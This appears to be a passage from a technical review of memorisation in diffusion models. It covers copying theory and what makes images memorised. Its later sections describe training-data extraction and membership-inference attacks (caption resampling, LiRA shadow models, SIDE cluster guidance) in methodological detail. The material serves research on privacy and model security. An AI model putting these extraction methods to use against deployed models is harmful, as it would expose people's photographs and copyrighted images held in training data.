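A network that has not learned to copy its training images could still produce only blurs. Its design is part of the reason it produces convincing faces instead. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of faces and gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 faces in each set, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With 1,000, the outputs looked like distorted training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that looked like nothing in either set. Favero and colleagues later ran the same kind of comparison at successive stages of training.

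A hundred thousand pictures are far too few to determine a distribution over images without further assumptions, so those assumptions must have come from the shared design and training procedure. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the denoiser splits each noisy image into patterns, keeps those that stand out from the noise and shrinks the others. The patterns are waves that run along the edges and across the smooth areas of that image.

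To find out whether this preference came from the photographs or from the network, they trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better. The networks came close to the best possible denoising but still kept some of the wave patterns, which made them slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that the preference comes from the network, though other kinds of network may not share it. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for it in convolutional U-Nets but not in transformers, which many recent image generators use. In a transformer, every part of an image can directly influence every other part.

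Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what a convolutional network would produce if it minimised the loss as well as its design allows. A convolutional network has two restrictions. Each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input, and the network applies the same weights at every position. The neighbourhood restriction alone changes the best denoiser from a weighted average of whole training images to one that works pixel by pixel:

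$$D(x)_q=\sum_{i} w_i(x_{\Omega_q})\,(y_i)_q,\qquad w_i(x_{\Omega_q})\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_{\Omega_q}-(y_i)_{\Omega_q}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $q$ is a pixel and $\Omega_q$ is the patch around it. The weights now compare patches, so the top left corner of the output can come from one training image and the bottom right from another. The second restriction adds patches from every other position as well. By itself, that restriction would allow only shifted copies of whole training images.

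The outcome is a mosaic of training patches that agree with their neighbours. If ten patches of an image could vary independently and the training set held 1,000 images, there would be up to $1{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{30}$, combinations. The theory also explains the familiar problem of figures with the wrong number of limbs. Late in generation, each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood, so nothing makes distant parts of the image agree.

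Kamb and Ganguli gave the theory and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images one by one. After they calibrated the patch size at each noise level, the theory explained a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in the outputs of convolution-only networks on four sets of small images. The figure was about 77% on CIFAR-10 for a network with attention, which links distant parts of an image. Few theories in deep learning predict individual outputs this well, but this one works best for networks much simpler than those in commercial use.

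Architecture alone does not prevent copying in such networks. As the patch grows to cover the whole image, the formula above becomes the copying denoiser again. When trained on small datasets, the U-Nets of Kadkhodaie and colleagues copied their training images, and so did those of Favero and colleagues, which included attention. A network's design mainly affects what it produces before copying takes over.

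### Larger models copy sooner but reach better quality

Most of these studies varied one or two factors at a time, but Marion and Wu varied dataset size, model size, batch size and learning rate within one set-up. They trained U-Nets of 3 million to 201 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. Larger datasets delayed copying in proportion to their size, slowed its spread, and let models reach better peak quality before it began. Larger models started copying sooner, but they also reached better peak quality before they did.

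That last result is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation. Enlarging the model and shrinking the dataset both made copying start earlier, but the larger model raised the best image quality and the smaller dataset lowered it. If only the ratio of parameters to examples mattered, both changes should have done the same harm. A developer who chose a small network to avoid copying would get worse pictures.

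Neither the FID nor the sliced Wasserstein distance, another measure of the distance between two sets of images, distinguished copying from generalising. Marion and Wu had also not predicted that, in a run with 2,048 images, both measures would fall, rise and then fall again. Partway through training, the model had a low training loss but imitated the data poorly. They suspected that the network learned coarse and fine detail at different speeds, but they found no pattern when they split the loss by noise level, and they have no explanation for the rise. The FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues have the same rise, most clearly for 1,024 faces, so quality can vary a good deal inside the window.

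### How much of the question remains open

Marion and Wu regard the absence of copying in large models as largely explained. The training time before a model starts copying grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with large datasets it is longer than any affordable training run. They want researchers to turn to what a model learns before copying starts and why its outputs are good.

Large models are unlikely to copy their whole datasets if copying begins only after a certain number of training steps per image. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on Imagen's 860 million pictures would begin to copy after about 260 billion steps. Even at 16 steps per image, it would take about 14 billion. But a hobbyist's model fine-tuned on twenty pictures would reach 16 steps per image after only 320 steps.

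Still, these figures extrapolate across four orders of magnitude from experiments on at most 32,768 small images. Marion and Wu found it hard to design an experiment that produced both decent pictures and eventual copying without excessive computation, and they offer the claim about practical training runs as a conjecture. Small experiments do not always scale: the unexplained bump in quality did not appear in their similar runs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The rule also describes only the typical example. Imagen reproduced some individual photographs, so a few examples must be memorised far more quickly than the rest, and repeated images and distinctive captions are likely causes.

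Another doubt concerns where in the denoising process copying arises. The theories of Bonnaire, Favero, Wu and their colleagues focus on low noise, where the empirical score is most jagged. Dodson, Gao and colleagues found in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) that copying arises at intermediate noise. They trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all 50,000. The first produced copies in 92.2% of samples and the second in none. They then generated images with one network, switching to the other for part of the noise range.

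| Noise range where the other network took over | Copies, mainly 1,000-image network | Copies, mainly 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| High (above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0% |
| Intermediate (0.14 to 8.4) | 0% | 92.2% |
| Low (below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0% |

Only the intermediate range of noise levels made a difference. Dodson and colleagues also added noise to unseen images and tested whether a single denoising step returned something close to a training image. The copying denoiser, computed from the exact formula, returned a near-copy almost every time at noise below 0.3. The network trained on 1,000 images did so most often at noise between about 1 and 5, in up to 26% of cases, and almost never at very low noise. It therefore copied its training set without matching the empirical score at the noise levels where the theories predict copying.

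One explanation is geometric. At high noise, the best denoiser for the training set averages over many images and is nearly linear, so even a perfect fit copies nothing. At low noise, a perfect fit would copy, but training hardly constrains the network on noisy versions of new images. Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\sigma$, so the noisy versions of a training image lie in a thin shell around it. In principle the loss fixes the best output everywhere, but at low noise the shells are small and separate, and a noisy version of a new image falls outside all of them. The network's output there depends in practice on its architecture. At intermediate noise, the shells are wide enough to include noisy versions of new images, and the best denoiser already points to a single training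 image, so a perfect fit would copy.

To test this, Dodson and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 pictures of cars and left out noise levels between 1 and 5. The share of copies fell from 78.8% to 0.7%, and the FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35.

These findings are consistent with the measured delay, which concerns finished images and holds wherever in the process the copying arises. They may also fit the formula of Favero and colleagues, in which the time to learn the jagged part, $P/\sigma^\nu$, is shorter at higher noise, so a network would learn to copy at intermediate noise long before it could at low noise. But their derivation assumes noise much smaller than the distance between training examples, an assumption that fails at intermediate levels. Dodson and colleagues found that the ability to produce good new images also seems to originate in the intermediate range, but they can't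 yet explain why theoretically.

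## Which training examples are memorised?

The number of training steps per image predicts when a model starts copying a set of distinct images. Within a real training set, however, a model copies some images far sooner than others. Duplicating an image in the set has the clearest effect, and giving it a distinctive caption has nearly as strong an effect. The evidence on whether models copy unusual images sooner is mixed.

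### Duplicated images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from large text-to-image models. Apart from a few outliers, these images occurred many times in the training data. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not due to repetition, but they mean a different kind of repetition.

Bonnaire and colleagues studied sets of distinct images, and copying began later in larger sets even when the model saw each image equally often. How often a model has seen an image therefore does not settle when it copies that image. What shrinks as the set grows is each image's share of the loss, and a duplicate has a larger share. If image $y_i$ fills $m_i$ of the $N$ entries in the training set, the weights in the best denoiser become

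$$w_i(x)\propto m_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and a perfect fit would produce that image in a share $m_i/N$ of its samples.

The training signal that pulls the network towards the image grows by the same factor. Favero and colleagues' argument implies that an image with 100 copies among 30,000 entries gets as much signal as an image in a set of 300. If copying starts at 300 steps per image, a model would start to copy the typical image after 9 million steps and the duplicated one after about 90,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply a rule about whole sets to single images.

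A model can copy duplicated training images and generalise on the rest. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with a duplicated subset and found that the generated images fell into two groups, one very similar to training images and one not. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added single images to a training set in varying numbers of copies and drew 100,000 samples from each model. An added image appeared among the samples only once the training set contained about eight copies of it, however unusual the image was.

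Web collections contain far more extreme cases of duplication. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) searched 8 million entries of LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, and found about 50 clusters of near-identical pictures. Each cluster had at least 250 entries, and together they had about 45,000. A few consisted of placeholder pictures from broken links.

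### Captions and labels

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced some of these clusters, but only where the entries also had similar captions. To separate the two effects, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images, sampling some of them five times as often as the others. They measured copying by comparing each generated image with its closest training image using SSCD, a network that detects copied pictures. They reported the 95th percentile of these scores because an average would hide a few copies among many new images.

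The score was 0.64 without duplicates, 0.66 when the repeated images kept the same caption, and 0.58 when the repeats had varied machine-written captions. Somepalli and colleagues compare a caption to a key that retrieves a particular image from the model. Giving one image several keys weakens its link to each.

They also fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with four kinds of caption. The model copied least when every image had the same caption and most when each had its own machine-written description. Captions of six random tokens led to less copying than the descriptions, so a distinctive caption seems to lead to more copying when it also describes the image.

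Gu and colleagues measured how labels affect copying in models that they trained from scratch. Their measure, effective model memorisation (EMM), is the size of the largest training set that a given model still copies almost entirely:

$$\mathrm{EMM}_\zeta=\max\{N : \mathbb E[R(\mathcal D)]\ge 1-\zeta,\ |\mathcal D|=N\}.$$

Here $R(\mathcal D)$ is the share of copies among the images the model generates after training on $\mathcal D$. Gu and colleagues set $\zeta$ to 0.1, so at least 90% of the outputs must be copies. They trained on sets of increasing size and interpolated to find the size at which the share fell to 90%.

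A model with a higher EMM is more prone to copying. For the standard model trained on CIFAR-10, the EMM was about 1,000 images. Shrinking the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16 raised it to just over 4,000, and shrinking them to 8 by 8 raised it to about 8,000. Models can still copy heavily when trained on more images than the EMM. With 16,000 training images at 8 by 8, more than 60% of the model's outputs were still copies.

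Class labels raised the share of copies. Gu and colleagues found about the same level of copying with random labels as with real ones, so the effect did not depend on the labels describing the images. It depended on the number of different labels. With 5,000 images, about 10% of the outputs were copies when all the images shared one label, and more than 90% were copies when Gu and colleagues spread the images at random over 1,000 labels. When they gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, more than 65% of the outputs were copies. The same model without labels produced no copies.

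The formula for the best denoiser helps explain this. With labels, the weighted average runs only over the training images that share the label, so 1,000 labels on 5,000 images leave about five images in each average. If every image has its own label, the best output for a label is its image, for every noisy input at every noise level. In the two-point example, if −1 has the label A and +1 has the label B, the best output for B is +1 everywhere, which is a flat line where the unlabelled denoiser has a steep step. Networks learn smooth functions first, which otherwise delays copying, but it doesn't help here because the function that copies is itself smooth.

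Many captions in a web collection are nearly unique, so text-to-image models are close to this case. Consistent with this, *Does Generation Require Memorization?* cites an observation by Wen and colleagues that, for certain prompts, the network's prediction converges to the same training image whatever the starting noise.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning often uses few images with specific captions. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 to 2,000 Imagenette pictures, captioning them either all as "a picture" or with their class. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the denoiser's weights, with LoRA, which keeps those weights fixed and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. The table shows the percentage of generated images that were copies.

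| Training images | Full, same caption | Full, class captions | LoRA (rank 1,024), class captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21.95 | 46.89 | 8.77 |
| 800 | 7.30 | 20.46 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.85 | 10.67 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The model copied a few hundred new images even though it had already trained on billions. With full fine-tuning, just naming the class made the share of copies about two to four times as large. LoRA at rank 16 produced no copies, but the test counted only whole-image copies in response to general captions, so a determined attacker might still succeed.

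The copying of the 10,000 LAION images in Somepalli and colleagues' experiments also came from fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion's original training data included LAION, but the model's copying scores on those images were much lower before fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning raised the scores, and so did training the text encoder, which turns captions into numbers.

### Unusual images

An image with few near neighbours might be easier to copy, because no similar images blur the denoiser's output. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) gives a criterion based on this idea. It approximates a diffusion model by a kernel density estimate and writes $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for the probability that a fresh example from the data source lands within a fixed distance of $x$. With $P$ training examples, about $P\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of them lie that close. In the limit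 of very high-dimensional data, the model generalises around $x$ if this number is large and copies if it is close to zero. For example, if $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is 1 in 10,000, a training set of 1,000 images has on average 0.1 images within that distance of $x$, and a set of a million has 100.

Merger and Goldt tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 models, measuring a training image's isolation by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied isolated images most. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in dense regions and lasted longest in sparse ones. A test that compares an image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images could favour this result, since an isolated image's second-nearest neighbour is far away by definition. The researchers therefore ran the same test on unseen photographs as a baseline.

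*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* found the opposite order. Its models were trained on 20,000 different strings from an artificial grammar that builds long strings out of shorter parts, some far more common than others. The models first copied strings made of common parts, although no string occurred twice. A common part recurs in many strings, so it gets extra training signal much as a duplicated image does. Removing duplicate examples does not remove this kind of repetition. Training sets with more rare strings took longer to memorise. The paper also reports the same preference for common features in image models.

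The studies may disagree partly because a model can store an example that it rarely generates. *From Modes to Memories* also used a measure based on the noise level at which a stored image begins to attract nearby noisy inputs. By this measure, a model can memorise an outlier from only a few copies, because the outlier has empty space around it. But the model rarely generates the outlier, because it carries little probability. The grammar study counted copied strings among a model's outputs, which would miss such cases. However, Merger and Goldt also counted generated images, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also define rarity differently, since Merger and Goldt use the distance between images and the grammar study uses the frequency of parts.

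Other results suggest that outliers play a modest role in memorisation by image models. Carlini and colleagues tried to extract the most unusual training images, and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen but none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Van den Burg and Williams found that the examples with the highest memorisation scores in VAEs were not necessarily outliers. The evidence is stronger for language models, where several studies reviewed in the grammar paper found rare or atypical texts over-represented among memorised ones.

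Somepalli and colleagues found that simple training images were more likely to be copied. An output's SSCD similarity to its closest training image had a correlation of about −0.3 with two measures of that training image's complexity, one of which was its compressed size. The finding is uncertain because SSCD sometimes gives high scores to unrelated images with plain textures.

### Does a generator have to memorise rare cases?

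Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that an accurate classifier has to memorise some labels. Photographs of each bird species, for example, fall into many subpopulations, such as kingfishers seen from below. Most are rare, so some appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ photographs labelled by species. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all bird photographs, memorising its one label will probably make the classifier right about other photographs from it. If it is far rarer, memorising the label barely improves accuracy. The classifier cannot tell from a single example how rare the subpopulation is, so the best policy is to memorise the label of every such example.

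The theorem puts a price on doing otherwise:

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{best possible error}+\tau_1\cdot(\text{expected number of unfitted one-off examples}),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each one-off example that the classifier fails to fit then adds at least $0.47/n$ to its error. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, so ignoring them all adds some 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%. If few subpopulations have a frequency near $1/n$, the price is negligible.

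*Does Generation Require Memorization?* extends the theorem to diffusion models, treating each noise level separately and replacing classification error with denoising error. At low noise, rare subpopulations remain distinct, so not fitting a one-off image adds a lot of error. At high noise, a kingfisher and a bee-eater look the same, so their subpopulations merge into larger ones that the training set covers well, and $\tau_1$ falls. A model therefore benefits from memorising fine detail but not overall composition.

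The paper tested this by training, above a chosen noise level, on one fixed noisy version of each image instead of the clean original. On 300 face photographs, the share of very close matches to training images fell from 48% to 30%, while the FID improved from 16.2 to 15.1. At least some of the copying in ordinary training was therefore unnecessary. Dodson and colleagues also reduced copying and improved the FID by leaving out intermediate noise levels, which supports the same conclusion.

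The low-noise half of the argument is weaker for generators than for classifiers. Feldman assumes "coupling", meaning that a model that is correct on one member of a subpopulation tends to be correct on the others. The two-point example breaks this assumption at low noise, because fitting the training points perfectly makes the denoiser's answers for nearby values worse. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorising rare features can still help a model handle new combinations of them.

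### Partial copies and shared structure

A model can also reproduce only part of a training image. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described "template verbatims", outputs that copy a training image largely intact. To identify one, a researcher has to find the original and mask the regions that differ. Newer systems still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

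Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, classify partial copies by which part of the picture the model repeated. Their method, FB-Mem, separates the main subject from the background in both the generated image and the training image with a segmentation network. It then compares the whole pictures, the subjects and the backgrounds using MS-SSIM, a similarity score based on brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. FB-Mem labels the image a verbatim copy if the whole picture's score passes a threshold, a foreground copy if only the subject's does, and a background copy if only the background's does. The distinction matters because a copied portrait in a new setting can do more harm than a copied plain backdrop.

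An analysis of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with FB-Mem used 500 prompts that earlier work had linked to memorised images, with 20 images generated per prompt. The outputs of a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images, often variations on one theme. Comparing each prompt's output only with the image originally paired with it would miss most of these matches. Existing remedies removed over 90% of the verbatim copies but left many foreground copies.

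The choice of similarity score also matters. Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated images by hand and checked how well automatic scores reproduced the labels. SSCD and MS-SSIM both separated verbatim copies from new images almost perfectly. At the usual thresholds, however, both were correct only about two-thirds of the time in distinguishing partial copies from new images.

Moving the threshold can change the result even more. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* trained ordinary diffusion models on small CIFAR-10 subsets and compared each generated image with its nearest training image, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The researchers set three thresholds, for possible, partial and exact copies. The table shows the percentage of generated images above each.

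| Similarity above | 300 training images | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (possible copy) | 79.0 | 75.9 | 53.4 |
| 0.925 (partial copy) | 67.2 | 58.0 | 11.9 |
| 0.95 (exact copy) | 56.6 | 43.4 | 0.08 |

A percentage of copies means little without the threshold used to identify them. With 3,000 images, the reported share of the model's outputs that are copies could be above 50% or below 0.1%, depending on that threshold.

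Fragments need a baseline as well, since a good model will sometimes produce a fragment that happens to be in the training set. The grammar study could calculate that baseline exactly. If $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the share of all valid fragments that occur in the training set, and $P_{\text{sampler}}$ is the share of the model's valid fragments that do, then

$$\lambda=\frac{P_{\text{sampler}}-P_{\text{fair}}}{1-P_{\text{fair}}}$$

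estimates how much of the output comes from copying. If the training set holds 20% of the valid fragments and 36% of the generated ones match it, $\lambda$ is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2. In the experiments $\lambda$ rose above zero before whole strings were copied, and the models overproduced common fragments during that period. A model whose training stopped there would be bland without reproducing any complete example.

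Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, looked for traces of the training set that do not depend on any copied image. They added the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen ones, and measured the relative gap between the model's average squared errors, $L$, on the two:

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{L_{\text{unseen}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}-1.$$

The gap was largest at intermediate noise and grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. Dividing CIFAR-10 into more classes also widened it, in line with Gu and colleagues' results on labels.

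For a second measure, Kaiser and Kollmann took the model's current guess at the finished picture at each stage of generation. They compared it with its 20 nearest training images and its 20 nearest unseen images of the same class, again using DINOv2 features. The guesses lay closer to the training images, and the difference grew with further training even though the guesses also moved closer to the unseen images. Kaiser and Kollmann call such effects structural memorisation. Neither measure shows memorisation as Cooper and Grimmelmann define it, because neither shows that anyone could recover a particular image. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how much a bias towards the training set makes extraction easier.

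## How much training data can be extracted from image and language models?

To extract a model's training images, an attacker has to get the model to produce them and then recognise them among its other outputs, without the originals for comparison. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) adapted an earlier attack on language models to do both, and later attacks on image models build on its method. The attacker has to know some of the training captions and be able to submit prompts, but doesn't need access to the weights.

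### Generating many images and keeping the ones that agree

The attacker submits the same caption 500 times, each time with different starting noise. If the outputs are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised a training image with that caption, since a model that had only learned what "a lighthouse at dusk" means would draw a different lighthouse each time. The attacker can therefore identify likely copies without having seen the originals.

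To measure agreement, Nasr and colleagues linked every pair of outputs that were nearly identical and looked for the largest group in which every image was linked to every other. If that group had at least ten images, they flagged it as a memorised picture. Looking for groups gave fewer false alarms than looking for matching pairs. The distance between two images was the root-mean-square difference between their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

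$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

Unrelated pictures with plain grey backgrounds score as similar on this measure, so the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and compared two images by their worst-matching pair of tiles.

### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues first tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images. Models copy repeated images far more readily, so they started with the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images. They generated 500 images per caption, or 175 million in total. Of the outputs flagged as possible copies, 94 lay within a distance of 0.15 of a training image. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye raised the total number of extracted images to 109.

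That is about one recovered image for every 3,200 captions, but the filter was accurate. An attacker who kept only the groups that agreed most closely could have collected 50 training images with no false positives. The clearest copies had distances below 0.05. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters.

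The total excludes recognisable pictures that are not near-exact copies, such as a portrait of Barack Obama that was more than 0.3 away from every training image. It also depends on which images the researchers searched for. Almost all the copies were of images that occurred at least 100 times in the training set, but the search began with the most-duplicated images, so it would have found few copies of less-duplicated ones.

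The researchers extracted images at a higher rate from Google's Imagen, which has 2 billion parameters. They tried only its 1,000 most-duplicated training images and recovered 23, or 2.3%, compared with 0.03% for Stable Diffusion. This overstates the difference between the models, because the 1,000 most-duplicated images in a training set are likely to be easier to extract than the 350,000 most-duplicated. But a test on outliers, chosen by their average distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours, also suggests that Imagen is more vulnerable. The researchers extracted three outliers from Imagen and none from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three occurred only once in the training set, so an image need not be repeated to be extracted from a large model. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to Imagen's greater capacity and longer training. They could not publish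 the extracted images because Imagen's training set is private.

### Small models, where everything can be checked

To study leakage under controlled conditions, the same researchers trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They generated about a million images without prompts and compared each one with the training images. This measured leakage but was not an attack, since an attacker would not have the training set.

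The ordinary distance failed here. Nearly every generated image within 0.05 of a training image showed a blue sky or a green landscape, and such pictures all resemble each other. Nasr and colleagues instead asked whether a generated image $\hat x$ was unusually close to one training image $x$, compared with the 50 training images nearest to it, the set $S$:

$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{0.5\cdot\text{average of }\ell_2(\hat x,y)\text{ over }y\in S}.$$

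One generated image of a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close, so its score was around 2. A true copy was 0.07 from its original, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away, so its score was below about 0.7. With this rule, the researchers found 1,280 different training images among the outputs, about 2.5% of the dataset.

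### Membership inference by comparing losses

Extraction recovered a small fraction of the training images. Membership inference, which reveals only whether an image was in the training set, worked on most of them.

The simplest membership inference attack works because training lowers a model's loss on its training examples. The attacker computes the model's loss on a picture and labels it a member of the training set if the loss falls below a fixed cut-off. This method is weak because some pictures are easier for the model than others. Suppose a blue sky has a loss of 0.01 whether or not the model trained on it, while a cluttered street scene has a loss of 0.05 if the model trained on it and 0.08 if not. A cut-off of 0.03 would label the sky a member and the street a non-member, whether or not the model trained on them.

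The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) sets a separate standard for each picture. The attacker trains "shadow" models on random subsets of similar data, so that some are trained on the picture and others are not. The attacker fits one bell curve to the picture's losses under the first group and another to its losses under the second, then checks which curve makes the target model's loss on the picture more likely. In the example, a loss of 0.05 on the street scene now clearly indicates that it was in the training data.

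A diffusion model's loss on a picture depends on how much noise is added. Nasr and colleagues tried all 1,000 noise levels. At very low levels the added noise is easy to predict for any picture, and at very high levels the task is too hard for any picture, so the loss at either extreme doesn't separate training pictures from unseen ones. The attack worked best between levels 50 and 300. That fits Kaiser and Kollmann's later finding that the gap between training and unseen images is widest at intermediate noise.

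At noise level 100, LiRA identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For the best classifiers trained on the same data, the share identified at that false-positive rate was less than 20%. Averaging the loss over several draws of noise and over mirror images raised the share of training images identified from 7% to 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The false-positive rate matters because most pictures an attacker might test were never in the training set. If an attacker tests a million photographs, of which 1,000 were in the training set, an attack with a 71% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 710 training images and 9,990 others, so only 7% of the flagged images are training images. With rates of 44% and 0.1%, it flags 440 training images and 999 others, so 31% are training images.

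LiRA requires shadow models and the target model's losses, which are usually available only to someone who has its weights. Each shadow copy of a model as large as Stable Diffusion would cost millions of dollars to train, so the 71% result applies only to small models. The attack also exposes different images from those recovered by extraction. The easiest images to identify were extremely unusual, and the hardest were all duplicates, because a model not trained on one copy may well have been trained on another.

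The two methods can also be combined. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of a picture and had the model fill it in 5,000 times. They ranked the results by the model's loss relative to that of a shadow model that had not seen the picture, and kept the best ten. Across 100 pictures, the reconstructions were much closer to the original when the model had trained on it. Someone who already has part of an image can therefore recover far more than someone who starts with nothing, and the same is true of text.

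### Diffusion models against GANs

A GAN's generator learns about the training set only indirectly, so it might be expected to leak less. Nasr and colleagues tested this by running LiRA on 256 GANs of three designs. They gave the attack the discriminator's loss, which a real attacker would seldom have. Even with this advantage, it identified fewer than 30% of the GANs' training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with roughly half for diffusion models.

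To compare extraction across models, they also generated about a million images from each of seven published models, all trained on the whole of CIFAR-10 by their original developers, and counted the distinct training images that each one reproduced.

| Model | Type | Training images recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
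| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

At the same FID of 2.9, the diffusion model yielded twice as many training images as the best GAN. The low rate of copying also explains why Gu and colleagues found no copies from a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. If about 300 of a million outputs are copies, a sample of 10,000 contains about three.

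The researchers concluded that better models leak more training data. This holds only loosely among the GANs, since DiffBigGAN made better pictures than E2GAN but leaked fewer training images. Their stronger evidence comes from following diffusion models through training. As the FID improved, the share of training images that LiRA identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. But the models with the best FID had also trained the longest, and longer training makes copying more likely whether or not it improves quality. The experiment cannot separate the effect of quality from that of training time, so it does not show that a developer must accept more leakage to get better pictures.

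Some images seem likely to be reproduced whatever the model. The researchers' own diffusion models reproduced 1,280 training images, and a StyleGAN that they trained on half the dataset reproduced 361. The two groups had 244 images in common, whereas about ten would be expected if each model had copied images at random.

### Extraction without captions

The attack on Stable Diffusion relied heavily on captions to guide the search for training images. For models that take no captions or labels, which had therefore seemed much safer, *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a substitute for captions from the model's own outputs.

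The attacker first generates a large batch of images and uses a separate image network to sort them into 100 clusters of similar pictures, discarding clusters whose members are too dissimilar. Each remaining cluster then serves as a label. For a small model, the attacker trains a classifier to predict the cluster $c$ from a noisy image $x_t$ and adds its gradient to the model's score at every step of generation:

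$$s_{\text{guided}}(x_t)=s_\theta(x_t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(c\mid x_t).$$

The added term points in the direction that makes the noisy image look more like the images in cluster $c$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For a large model such as Stable Diffusion, the attacker instead fine-tunes the model with LoRA to accept the cluster as a label. The attack requires the model's weights but none of its training data.

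Chen and colleagues compared SIDE with unguided generation and with guidance from an ordinary classifier not trained on noisy images. The table gives the percentage of generated images that were close copies. They identified close copies by pixel distance for CIFAR-10 and by an SSCD score above 0.6 for the other datasets.

| Training data | Images generated | Unguided | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
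|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.51 | 1.62 | 2.61 |
| 25,000 CelebA faces | 50,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |
| LAION (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 512,000 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.131 |

SIDE performed best on every dataset, but outside CIFAR-10 close copies remained rare. The CelebA figure amounts to 15 images out of 50,000, and the ImageNet figure to one. A looser standard gives much larger numbers. On the CelebA subset, 20.5% of SIDE's outputs had an SSCD score between 0.4 and 0.5, more than twice the share for the ordinary classifier. Images in that range share features with a training image but are not near-exact copies, so they do not count as extraction by Nasr and colleagues' definition.

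The models without captions were also heavily trained. With 1,000 passes through 25,000 faces in batches of 64, the CelebA model took about 16 training steps per image, the same number at which Favero and colleagues' network began to copy CIFAR-10. Less data could presumably have been extracted if training had stopped earlier. On Stable Diffusion, the researchers checked only for images that others had already found to be memorised, so the test could not reveal new ones.

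Chen and colleagues support the method with a theorem that a model conditioned on a label is closer to the training images with that label than an unconditioned model is. The theorem assumes an ideal amount of data and an ideal fit. Under those assumptions it would also hold for a model that produced only new images, so it explains why labels help target the attack but not why the model copies. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence on why models copy, because their experiments made a model copy by giving its training images random labels.

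### Books from open-weight language models

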